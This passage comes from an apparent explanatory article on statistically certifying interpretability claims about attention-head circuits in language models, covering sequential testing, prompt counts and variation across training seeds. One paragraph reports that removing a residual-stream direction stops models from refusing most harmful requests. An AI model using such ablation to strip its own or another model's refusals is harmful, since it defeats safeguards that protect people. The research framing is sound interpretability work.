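|---|---|
| 95% | about 180 |
| 91% | about 5,200 |
| 90.5% | about 21,000 |

Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the work required, so a claim that is only just true can take far more work to establish than a similar claim about another model.

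The usual practice is to measure the success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether it exceeds the threshold. He and colleagues tested this procedure in six GPT-2 models on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It confirmed these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Sampling error alone can produce rates like these. A set with a true success rate of 89.5% will succeed on more than 90 out of 100 random prompts about 39% of the time.

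He and colleagues instead keep a running score that starts at 1 and changes after each prompt. If the claim is false, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Researchers can therefore check the score after every prompt and confirm the claim as soon as it reaches 20. In 3,600 trials on the claims that were false by half a point, this method never confirmed one.

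The researchers then used the method on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test, they registered the claim and a predicted range for the number of prompts it would need. The method confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 prompts, and the number fell within the predicted range in 89% of cases. The researchers expected most claims to pass because they registered a claim only if a set of heads had already beaten the threshold in a pilot study, so the 99% confirmation rate doesn't apply to claims about circuits in general. The result does show that researchers can use a pilot study to predict how many prompts a reliable test will need.

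Showing that no smaller circuit would do takes much more work, because it means ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 prompts per model, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the researchers could establish the exact number of heads needed.

The number of heads needed for a task can differ between networks that perform about equally well. In ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in the random seed, accuracy on the indirect-object task was between 91% and 99%. One head was enough in two of the runs, two heads in four and three heads in three. In the last run, the smallest set that the search found had five heads. The number can also change during training. In one run it changed twelve times while accuracy stayed above 94%. A correct description of one network may therefore be wrong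 for a network trained from a different seed, or for the same network a few thousand steps later.

### Certified answers to the wrong question

Certifying a claim does not show that it was the right claim to make. In five of the models, He and colleagues needed at most 200 prompts to certify that removing some direction from the residual stream stops the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. The result is useful, but it doesn't establish what the direction represents or how the model normally uses it. The guarantee also covers only prompts like those in the sample, whereas the compact proofs for permutation networks covered every possible input.

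The method would also certify a dormant pathway if patching it changed the output often enough. It could certify one of Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps on a network with random weights. If every patch succeeded and the threshold were 90%, D\* would be log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, and the minimum would be only 28 prompts. The certificate would be correct because the patches work, but the network would have no mechanism for the task.
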